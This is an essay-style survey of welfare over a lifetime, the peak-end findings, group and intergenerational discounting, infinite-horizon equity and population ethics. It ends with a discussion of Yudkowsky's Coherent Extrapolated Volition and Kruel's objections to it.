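During the 1980 presidential campaign, Ronald Reagan asked Americans, "Are you better off than you were four years ago?" Bradley points out that a theory of lifetime welfare alone can't answer this question, because answering it requires comparing two parts of the same life.

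Bramble is happy for people to keep asking how well someone fared during part of a life, but he treats the answers as metaphors or shorthand. When a woman says that her twenties were her best years, she may mean that the events of those years will have added an unusually large amount to her lifetime welfare by the time she dies. Bradley replies that this gives us a good definition of how well she fared in her twenties. If Bramble accepts it, they disagree only about whether the welfare of a life explains the welfare of its parts or the reverse.

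But the translation doesn't always work. Cullity argues that Nelson Mandela's life was better for him because he triumphed over adversity, including his imprisonment on Robben Island. If the prison years made his life better, Bramble's shorthand seems to imply that they were good years, but a friend who asked Mandela how he was doing in prison wouldn't have been asking how those years affected his life as a whole. Cullity raises a similar problem for Broome, who suggests that finishing a project can make all the earlier work good for a person at the time. In Mandela's case, this would mean that prison was good for him while he was there, which Cullity finds hard to accept.

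Periods also seem to matter for equality. Bradley describes two societies in which everyone has the same lifetime welfare. We can suppose that everyone in the first is always at 5, while in the second, half the people are at 10 and half at 0 on any given day, and they switch often enough that everyone averages 5. If only lifetimes matter, neither society is better. But in the second, some people are always miserable while others are very comfortable, and some philosophers, such as Dennis McKerlie, object to inequality at a particular time.

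Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, thinks that anyone who shares this objection must either stop valuing each life separately or find a way to fit the objection into a theory that values lives separately. Bramble can reply that the turns even out, as they do when two friends alternate washing up. That is harder to accept for misery than for chores, because someone at 0 today needs help today, even if she was at 10 yesterday.

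### How people remember pain

Psychological experiments suggest that people don't judge an experience by adding up how each moment felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 (69%) chose the long one.

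The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. The researchers explained the choice by the *peak-end rule*, according to which people remember an experience by roughly averaging its worst moment and its last. Suppose the discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 6 over the extra half-minute. Added up second by second, the discomfort is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. On the peak-end rule, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7, so the men remember the long one as less bad.

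Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried something similar on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, in *Memories of Colonoscopy*. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made the last part less painful. These patients later rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, while the others rated it 4.9. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, then, but it was small.

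Later work has produced stronger evidence that people neglect an experience's duration than that they give special weight to its end. In *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (2022), Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results and found that people's overall ratings had a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of peak and end. The simple average of the whole experience predicted the ratings about as well, and the experience's duration had almost no effect. In *Questioning the End Effect* (2016), Tully and Meyvis found little sign that endings carry extra weight just because they are endings.

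### How people rate whole lives

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked each participant to rate how desirable a fictional woman's whole life was and how much happiness it contained. The woman, Jen, was extremely happy and then died suddenly and painlessly, at 30 in some versions and at 60 in others. Some versions added five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest.

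Doubling the length of her life made almost no difference to the ratings, while adding the five pleasant years lowered them. The researchers called this drop the "James Dean effect", after the actor who died at 24. They also found the reverse, which they named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn. People rated a terrible life as better when it had extra years that were bad but less terrible. The James Dean effect appeared in both students and older adults, even when the same people rated both versions one after the other.

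People may have been judging the lives by their average. Suppose Jen's very happy years score 8 each and the extra ones score 5.

| Jen's age at death | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 480 | 8.0 |
| 35, after five milder years | 265 | 7.6 |
| 65, after five milder years | 505 | 7.8 |

Jen's average welfare doesn't change when her happy life doubles in length, and it falls when the milder years are added. The average also rises when a terrible life ends with years that are less terrible. So the findings don't show that people give extra weight to endings. They also don't show that the average is a good measure of welfare, because Jen would have no reason to turn down five pleasant years to protect her average.

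These experiments measure how people judge experiences and lives, and those judgements can be wrong. The men in the cold-water experiment had felt all of the discomfort, yet most chose the trial with more of it, which suggests that they misremembered it. The people who rated Jen's life may have been admiring a neat story or judging how happy she usually was.

The findings still matter to philosophers who rely on people's reactions to imaginary lives. If people neglect duration and judge by how things end, they may prefer the rising life to the falling one for reasons that have little to do with what is good for anyone. Velleman can answer that a minute in cold water has no story, and that the two marriages in his example last equally long and end equally well. His examples of struggles that pay off are therefore better evidence than the simple contrast between rising and falling lives.

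### Doubts about a lifetime quantity

A sceptic might say that people sum up lives in different ways for different purposes, and that there is no level of lifetime welfare that could make these judgements right or wrong. Bramble accepts lifetime welfare but denies that people have welfare at particular moments. This sceptic could take the opposite view, and agree that toothache is bad for a person while she has it.

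The difficulty of adding welfare gives the sceptic some support. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for a similar operation for welfare, such as joining segments of lives one after another, and finds that every candidate he examines carries highly controversial commitments about what is good. If Velleman is right, for example, the value of two joined segments depends on how their events are related, so their separate values don't determine it.

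Personal identity is another source of doubt. Bradley points out that if nobody remains the same person over time, there is no such thing as lifetime welfare, although a pleasure can still be good for whoever has it. Even if people persist, it can be unclear how many lives there are. Suppose someone enjoys 10 units of pleasure and then splits into two people, who enjoy 10 units each. On one well-known theory, there were two people all along who shared their early years, so their lives are worth 20 each, or 40 in total. Bradley thinks 30 is more plausible, which he gets by adding up the pleasures instead of the lives.

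The sceptic can accept that people are sometimes mistaken about parts of their own lives. A woman with dementia may remember a miserable marriage as a happy one, and her family would say she is wrong about those years. It is harder for the sceptic to explain why some comparisons between whole lives seem true whatever anyone thinks of them. If two lives are alike except that one also contains a month of severe pain that leads to nothing and is later forgotten, almost everyone would say the life with the pain is worse for the person living it.

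A more moderate sceptic could agree and say only that lives have no exact totals. On this view, some lives are better than others, but many pairs can't be ranked, perhaps including the lives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, 2. The 25-year-old would then have good reason to avoid a career that would make every decade worse and leave her with nothing to be proud of. But if one career offered an easy youth and the other an easy old age, there might be no answer to which was better for her.

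## Combining many people's preferences across generations

Strotz showed that someone whose tastes stay the same can keep to her plans if she discounts at a constant rate. A group of such people may still abandon its plans, and may not even have a coherent ranking of its options.

Suppose three siblings inherit a farm and can work it, rent it out or sell it. Anna ranks working it first, renting second and selling third. Ben ranks renting first, selling second and working it third. Carla ranks selling first, working it second and renting third. Each ranking is consistent, but as a group the siblings prefer working to renting, renting to selling, and selling to working, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

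The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete group ranking without cycles. If such a rule satisfies the Pareto condition and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that whenever one particular person strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.

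Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank options. If the siblings could measure the strength of their preferences on a common scale, they could add up the strengths and get a ranking with no cycles. But even a group that can do this has problems when benefits arrive at different times.

### A couple with different discount factors

Suppose Sam has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and his wife Rosa has one of 0.9. They share every benefit and decide by averaging the value each of them places on it. They first choose between 10 units now and 13 next year, then plan a similar choice ten years ahead.

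| Option | Value to Sam | Value to Rosa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 in year 1 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 in year 10 | 0.01 | 3.49 | 1.75 |
| 13 in year 11 | 0.006 | 4.08 | 2.04 |

They take 10 now over 13 a year later, but plan to wait for 13 in year 11 rather than take 10 in year 10. When year 10 comes, they will again face a choice between 10 at once and 13 a year later, and they will take the 10.

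Neither has changed their mind, since Sam always prefers the 10 and Rosa always prefers to wait. But Sam gives almost no weight to anything ten years away, so Rosa effectively decides what they plan for that date. When the date arrives, Sam cares about it again.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2011; final version 2015) shows that if people get the same utility from each benefit but discount it differently, any weighted average of their preferences is *present-biased*, meaning that the group becomes less patient as a benefit gets closer. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists use this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe impulsive individuals. A researcher who averages a population's choices might therefore find present bias even if nobody in the population has it.

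### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

A group doesn't have to use an average. It could, for example, judge each plan by how the worst-off member fares. Jackson and Yariv asked whether any rule that gives each plan a number could avoid reversals. They assumed that everyone shares one stream of benefits and discounts exponentially, and they required three things of the rule:

- Its numbers change smoothly as the benefits change.
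- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the rule does too.
- Its ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

They call the third requirement time consistency. They proved that if every member has a different discount factor, any rule that meets all three requirements must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

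Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a rule meeting the third requirement must discount exponentially, with a single discount factor. Jackson and Yariv's proof starts from this result and shows that the factor must belong to one of the members, because otherwise the rule would sometimes reject what everyone wants.

This is easy to see if the rule is more patient than every member. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rule ranks 10.8 next year above 10 now, since 10.8 × 0.95 is 10.26. But 10.8 next year is worth only 5.4 now to Sam and 9.72 to Rosa, so they both prefer 10 now.

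If the rule's factor lies between Sam's and Rosa's, we need a plan with three dates. Suppose the factor is 0.7, and someone offers them 47 extra units now and 100 extra in two years if they give up 140 next year.

| Discount factor | Now | Next year | In two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, 0.5 | +47 | −70 | +25 | +2 |
| The rule, 0.7 | +47 | −98 | +49 | −2 |
| Rosa, 0.9 | +47 | −126 | +81 | +2 |

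Sam accepts because he gets something now and cares less about the later loss. Rosa accepts because she gives a lot of weight to the last payment. The rule gives the loss more weight than Sam does and the last payment less weight than Rosa does, so it rejects an offer they both want. A similar offer exists for any other discount factor between theirs.

The final step uses the same kind of argument to show that the rule must share that member's utility function as well as their discount factor. The argument needs more than two dates, because if the couple only had to choose between this year and next, they could use the average factor of 0.7 without going against a shared preference.

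Unlike Arrow's dictator, Jackson and Yariv's can be a different person in different groups. For example, a rule could always follow the most patient member or the one with the median discount factor. Majority voting can produce a cycle rather than the median member's choice. In Jackson and Yariv's example, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Compared with the status quo, plan A adds 1 unit in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Plan B adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3. A majority prefers A to the status quo, the status quo to B, and B to A.

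| Voter's discount factor | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 | B, A, status quo |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | status quo, B, A |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | A, status quo, B |

Two of the three voters prefer plan A to the status quo, two prefer plan B to plan A, and two prefer the status quo to plan B. Cycles like this exist whenever no majority shares a discount factor, unless the available plans are severely limited.

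In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Tokens of three colors stood for three periods. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

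Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the experiment didn't test whether people change their plans. Each participant compared, for example, 105 blue tokens with 160 red ones, and separately 105 red tokens with 160 grey ones. Nobody chose a plan, received the first payment and then chose again.

### Ways to keep to a plan

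The simplest solution is to adopt one member's discount factor. If the couple uses Rosa's, they will wait for the 13 every time, but Sam will have no say in decisions about timing. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) notes that researchers have proved that choosing one rate everybody endorses is equivalent to following one member, so it has the same problem.

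Millner and Heal argue that groups have another option, because Jackson and Yariv's requirement of time consistency includes something else as well. It also requires *time invariance*, which means using the same ranking of future benefits at every date. A group that gives this up can stay time-consistent by changing how much each member counts. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor γᵢ, then after t years the weight has to be

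wᵢ·γᵢᵗ / (the sum of the same expression over all members)

Sam's weight starts at half and falls to about 36% after one year, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten. In year 10 the couple therefore values the 13 at about 11.7 and waits for it, as planned.

These shifting weights give the same ranking as judging every plan from the original date with fixed weights. A couple would get this ranking if they always asked which plan looked best on their wedding day. But the result depends on the starting date. If Sam and Rosa had married in year 10, with equal weights, they would take the 10.

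Shifting the weights seems unfair to Sam, but Millner and Heal give an example in which keeping them fixed seems worse. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday and split it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share, while Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who still gave them equal weight and looked only to the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already enjoyed her money. Counting benefits from the day of the inheritance meets this objection, because the total then includes Ada's ten good years.

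They also cite a study of household spending that rejected a model with a single household discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift as in the formula.

Suppose a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and in every period the people then alive decide how much to extract. Some care a lot about their descendants and others don't. Each generation weighs its own members' views, and neither the dead nor the unborn can take part. For successive generations, Millner and Heal think it more realistic to assume that the weights given to members' views start afresh each time. Each generation may then want its successors to extract less than they will choose to.

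Some groups can avoid the conflict by dividing things up. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) shows that time-consistent aggregation becomes possible if members' shares of consumption can change over time. Ada can consume early and Bertha late, so they don't need a common discount factor. *Collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) found that property rights over common resources, or votes on public goods, can do better than a planner with time-invariant preferences. The climate, however, can't be divided between Ada and Bertha.

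Another approach is Strotz's consistent planning, in which the group chooses only among plans it will actually carry out. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies it to a firm whose shareholders disagree about how soon they want dividends. Under this approach, Sam and Rosa would admit today that they will take the 10 in year 10, and make their other plans accordingly. They would lose the 13, which both know they would have planned for if they could bind themselves.

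Even if the couple could bind themselves, they might find it hard to work out the best plan. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies agents who act for several people with different discount factors, and shows that the best strategy may need memory. The couple's case suggests why. Their choices today and in year 10 look identical, but judged from today, they should take the 10 today and wait in year 10. A strategy without memory would treat both choices the same way. Deciding whether a strategy without memory can reach a given level of total welfare is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

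Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, weaken the Pareto condition so that a planner has to respect a preference only if every individual in every generation shares it, including people not yet alive. She can then discount exponentially and satisfy this condition while giving some weight to everyone. But if the time horizon is long enough, she generally has to be more patient in the long run than the most patient individual.

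Suppose a new Sam and a new Rosa are born each year and care only about benefits from their birth onward. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 could give the first Rosa a weight of 1, the second 0.05, the third 0.0475, and so on. A benefit next year then counts for 0.9 through the first Rosa and 0.05 through the second, or 0.95 altogether. A benefit in two years counts for 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.9025 through the first three Rosas, which is 0.95². The planner can do the same for the Sams, with different weights, so nobody is ignored.

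A planner with a factor of 0.8 couldn't do this for long. The first Rosa's weight on distant benefits shrinks by 10% a year and the planner's by 20%, so eventually the first Rosa's contribution alone would exceed the planner's total.

The drawback is that this planner can overrule everyone alive. With a discount factor of 0.95, she gives up 10 now for 10.8 next year, although today's Sam and Rosa both prefer the 10. Next year's generation wants the 10.8, so the preference for the 10 isn't unanimous across generations. That may be a good reason to overrule the living, but an elected government could find it difficult to do so. It would also have to know what later generations will want.

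### What discount rates economists recommend

In 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey of 2,160 economists on the right real interest rate for valuing measures against climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and a mean of 4%, according to *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018).

Weitzman combined the answers as Sam and Rosa combined theirs, by averaging the weights that people's rates imply for each future date. If the answers follow a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values, the group's discount rate after t years is

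m / (1 + t·s²/m)

where m is the mean answer and s is the standard deviation. In his survey m was 3.96% and s was 2.94%. The group's rate therefore falls from about 4% now to 1.9% after 50 years, 1.2% after 100 and 0.7% after 200. A benefit a century away has about 12% of its present weight, compared with 2% at a constant rate of 3.96%.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends this as intuitive, because people with high discount rates barely care about the distant future, and the method mostly leaves decisions about it to people with low rates. The British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments have all recommended rates that fall over time. But a government that restarted a schedule like Weitzman's each year would face the couple's problem. Today it would approve a project that costs 100 in a century and returns 102 a year later, because its rate for that year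 is about 1.2%. A century later, it would apply a rate of 4% to the same year and cancel the project.

Weitzman's survey also didn't show why the economists disagreed. A person may discount future benefits because they come later, or because she expects people to be richer by then and to need them less. Economists often separate these reasons with the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = ρ + η·g

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. Two economists who disagree about g might both accept new evidence about growth, but evidence wouldn't settle a disagreement about ρ.

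Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 experts about each part of the Ramsey rule, and about the discount rate they would recommend for public projects lasting more than 100 years, ignoring project-specific risks. The median recommendation was 2% and the mean 2.3%, and answers ranged from 0 to 10%. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule, partly because it ignores uncertainty.

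They agreed more about which rates were acceptable. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. This agreement may be enough for a government that needs to choose a rate, but rates within that range give very different results over a century. A benefit of 1 million in 100 years is worth about 370,000 today at 1%, 138,000 at 2% and 52,000 at 3%. Earlier advice on climate policy differed even more. Nicholas Stern's central rate of 1.4% makes the same benefit worth about 249,000, while William Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5% makes it worth about 12,000.

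A constant discount rate of 2% would keep plans consistent over time. But if we treat the experts' rates as preferences, Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that using that rate gives weight only to the experts who favor exactly 2%. The others may accept this as a fair compromise, though future generations took no part in the survey.

### Equal treatment when the future has no end

A pure time preference of zero gives every generation equal weight. Frank Ramsey thought that favoring earlier generations showed only a weak imagination. Adding up everyone's equally weighted welfare works if there is a last generation, but otherwise the sum may be infinite. A future in which every generation has a welfare of 1 then has the same total as one in which the first generation has 0 and all the others have 1, although the first future is clearly better.

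Economists have looked for a better way to score endless futures. They usually ask for two properties:

- *Anonymity*: if two generations swap welfare levels, the future is neither better nor worse.
- *Strong Pareto*: if one generation gains and none loses, the future is better.

Exponential discounting satisfies strong Pareto but violates anonymity, because a benefit counts for less if it goes to a later generation. Long-run average welfare satisfies anonymity but violates strong Pareto, because a gain to one generation doesn't change the average.

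Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no method of giving each endless future a numerical score can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto if it is also continuous, meaning that small changes in welfare never make the score jump. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no such method exists even without continuity. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) adds that this is true even if welfare has only two possible levels.

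We can prove the result using only two welfare levels, 0 and 1. We list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in an infinite sequence and assign one to each generation. For any number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the future in which generations whose fractions are below r have welfare 1 and the others have welfare 0. Future B(r) is the same except that one more generation has welfare 1. By strong Pareto, B(r) must have a higher score than A(r).

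If s is larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so A(s) gives a welfare of 1 to infinitely many generations that have 0 in A(r). B(r) does this for only one generation. If that generation has 0 in A(s), anonymity lets us swap its welfare in B(r) with that of a generation that has 0 in B(r) but 1 in A(s). Strong Pareto then ranks A(s) above B(r), so the gap between the scores of A(r) and B(r) lies entirely below the gap between those of A(s) and B(s). Each value of r therefore has its own gap, which contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more values of r than fractions, so no such scores can exist.

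The result rules out scores, but futures can still be ranked without them. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) distinguishes a *social welfare order*, which ranks every pair of futures, from a *social welfare function*, which represents such an order with numbers. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that orders with both properties exist. But later work showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so a planner couldn't use one.

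Some weaker versions of the Pareto condition allow a score. Suppose the condition requires only that a future rank as better when *every* generation gains, and welfare comes in whole-number levels from 0 upward. The welfare of the worst-off generation can then serve as the score, since it rises whenever everyone gains. This score treats all generations alike, but it ignores any gain that doesn't reach the worst-off. If the condition instead requires a future to rank as better whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses, no score that treats all generations alike can satisfy it. Economists are still looking for conditions between these two, most recently in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

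A planner can also use an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The most cautious one uses only anonymity and strong Pareto. It ranks one future above another only if some generations in the second can swap places so that nobody is better off there than in the first and someone is worse off. This ranking doesn't settle whether the first generation should give up 5 units so that every later one can have 1.

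Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion adds up welfare generation by generation and prefers the future whose running total eventually stays ahead. Here the sacrifice puts the total ahead from the seventh generation on, so the criterion favors it. But the criterion can't rank a future with welfare levels of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against one with 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the lead changes with every generation. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that even this partial ranking can't be represented by assigning each future a number.

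These results may matter less in practice, because humanity probably won't last forever. A constant yearly chance that history ends works like Tarsney's rate r. If that chance is 0.1% and welfare is constant, the expected total is about 1,000 years' worth of welfare. The sum is finite even though every generation that exists counts equally. But if there is any chance that history never ends, the expected total may be infinite again.

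### People whose existence depends on the plan

The rules so far assume a fixed list of people, or at least of generations. But large policies change who is born, because they affect who meets whom and when people have children. Parfit argued that after a century or two, a society that used up its resources would contain none of the people who would have lived if it had conserved those resources.

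Suppose everyone alive today prefers using up the resources to conserving them, and the people living in 200 years will have lives worth living under either policy. None of those future people would exist under both policies, so neither policy makes any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the Pareto condition counts only people who exist either way, it favors using up the resources, even if later generations would be much poorer than the people who would have lived under conservation. Feng and Ke's condition doesn't settle the choice, because it depends on the preferences of every individual in every generation, and the two policies produce different individuals.

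We could try applying the Pareto condition to whoever exists in both outcomes we are comparing. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, with three possible people, where this leads to a cycle. The following numbers also produce a cycle, with a dash for someone who never exists.

| Outcome | Lee | Mona | Nia |
|---|---|---|---|
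| X | 2 | 1 | – |
| Y | – | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | – | 2 |

Only Mona exists in both X and Y, and she is better off in Y. Only Nia exists in both Y and Z, and she is better off in Z. Only Lee exists in both Z and X, and he is better off in X. So Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z.

A cycle can arise even when nearly everyone, rather than a single person, favors each step. Imagine a million and one possible people, with one of them missing from each outcome. At every step, the person with the highest welfare disappears, the missing person appears at the bottom, and the other 999,999 all gain one unit. After a million and one steps, we are back at the first outcome. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* proves that even a very limited extension of the Pareto condition to possible people produces cycles.

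We can avoid the cycle by ignoring who the people are. X, Y and Z each contain one person at 2 and one at 1, so if we extend anonymity to different people, all three are equally good. This also lets us say that the poorer society in 200 years is worse than the richer one, at least if they are the same size. But then a gain to everyone who exists in both outcomes is no longer enough to make an outcome better. If the societies differ in size, we also need something like Broome's level at which adding a person is neither good nor bad, and people disagree about where that level is.

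Planning by preferences instead of welfare is harder still, because a plan also affects what people want. Suppose a government can either preserve a large forest or build cities in its place. People who grow up near the forest would hate to lose it, while people who grow up in the cities would never miss it. Each plan produces a population that approves of it, so asking people afterwards wouldn't show which plan was better. Comparing how strongly each population approved, as Bykvist does for a single person's possible lives, would give governments a reason to raise people who are easy to please. The planner could instead ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is called their extrapolated volition. This might correct for a narrow upbringing, but the planner would still have to choose which possible population to ask.

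## Whether humanity has wants that reflection would reveal

People often want things because they are misinformed, so a planner who followed humanity's present wishes for centuries could do great harm. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is about what goal to give an extremely powerful AI, is the best-known proposal for following humanity's extrapolated volition instead.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Working out what someone would choose if they knew more is called extrapolation, and people do it all the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal,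 gives the example of someone who goes to fetch a friend some orange juice, finds only lemonade in the refrigerator, and brings that.

### From Fred to humanity

The AI Yudkowsky proposed would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Arbital describes these changes as knowing more, considering more arguments, and having better self-knowledge with some extra self-control.

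The wish to be a better person can overrule a decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of it one day. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

He uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find some wishes of a vastly more educated Fred incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Bykvist's woman, who would prefer marriage if single and single life if married, is also muddled.

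Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people treat their friends this way, because people predict badly and are too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument for box B and still wants box A, a friend should accept his choice. Yudkowsky thinks an AI calls for different precautions.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few strongly object. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the world's cheesecake, but a poor reason to make people eat it.

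The AI would leave people's options open where their future wishes were unpredictable, and wait for them to decide. It would shut down safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all. Yudkowsky soon doubted that programmers should fix even these rules in advance. He came to see the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

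Arbital illustrates the division with paperclips and pizza. However much they learned, nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. It could even help someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, by offering all three at once or by making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

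The proposal's main attraction is that it allows for moral mistakes. Ancient Greeks who wrote their own values into such a machine might have committed humanity to glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead told it to work out what they would want after learning more, they could have corrected their own errors. People with opposed values might also agree on the procedure, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it. However, the electron has a mass whatever the scientists believe, and it is less clear that people already have wants that reflection could discover.

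### Kruel's forager

In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Alexander Kruel denies that humanity has wants that reflection would reveal. He imagines a forager who wants to kill plenty of animals and become chief. In other circumstances, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. Kruel thinks that each set of values is what the man wants in those circumstances and that neither is what he "really" wants, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the forager really wants to do mathematics and doesn't know it.

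The forager's case goes beyond Fred's because education would change what the forager is trying to get. Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is, so the information changes only his choice of box.

Kruel also argues that learning to reason well changes people's goals as well as their methods. A man might study to hunt better and feed his tribe, and later want to end poverty in a distant country. Or he might be inclined to cooperate with a partner until he learns game theory and starts to cheat.

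The second example is less convincing. Suppose each partner gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and his victim 0. A purely selfish man does better by cheating, whatever his partner does. But if he cares equally about both of them, he should compare their combined totals, which are 6 for cooperating and 5 for cheating if his partner cooperates, and 5 and 2 if his partner cheats. One can rightly reply to Kruel that game theory gives such a man no reason to cheat unless he confuses himself. But studying it might still make him more selfish, and then his ends would have changed.

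Another reply is that the forager and the mathematician may share deeper goals, such as earning the respect of their peers. Perhaps they do, but a goal broad enough to cover both hunting and proving theorems gives a planner little guidance about either.

The strongest reply is that Kruel asks the informed self the wrong question. The mathematician does not want to hunt, but he should be asked what the *forager* should want. Someone who has just seen a good film may not want to see it again, yet may still recommend it to a friend. This answers the cases where knowledge removes a desire, including Kruel's example of a film that nobody would watch if they already knew it.

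It doesn't settle which values the mathematician should use when he advises the forager. If he accepts the forager's ends, he can recommend better hunting grounds but can't correct any mistake about what is worth wanting. If he uses his own values, he may tell the forager to stop killing animals. The film example avoids this difficulty because friends often have similar tastes.

A much-improved self may also be a poor adviser. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader describes the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected self might find the ordinary self's life so inferior that it would recommend death. The reader suggests giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that the person could really acquire. This would probably make the adviser more sympathetic, but it doesn't help with Kruel's case, because the forager could have acquired the mathematician's education.

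Someone else replied to Kruel that there can still be a fact about what a person wants even if his values depend on circumstances. The full description is just longer, because it has to include what he would want in each set of circumstances. A planner could then respect the wish to hunt where meat is scarce and a different wish where there are supermarkets. But if circumstances include education, the planner still has to decide which education should count.

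### Different orders of learning

Suppose a woman reads two persuasive books, one arguing that only pleasure matters and the other that loyalty to family comes first. Whichever she reads first makes her sceptical of the other. Both orders give her the same information and the same time to think, but she ends up with different values depending on the order. With ten arguments, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. Her mood when she hears an argument might also affect whether she accepts it.

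An AI could deal with this by predicting the results of many orders and acting on what they have in common. It would probably find that, after almost any course of reading, she wants enough to eat. But it couldn't require every order to lead to the same conclusion. If each order independently had a 95% chance of leading to a particular conclusion, 10 orders would all lead to it about 60% of the time, and 100 orders only 0.6%. Someone has to decide how much agreement is enough and which orders to include.

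The result also depends on the world in which the imagined learning takes place. One critic of the proposal imagines researchers who believe in astrology and build a simulated world where it is true. People who lived there for centuries would gather excellent evidence that the planets govern their lives, but that conclusion would be false in our world.

Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable endpoints, each the best by its own standards, and was content with any that was a good place to live. Another defender imagines a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together and debating until a large majority favours a plan. Slight changes in the setup might lead to a different plan, but this defender would be happy with a random choice among the plans such debates produce.

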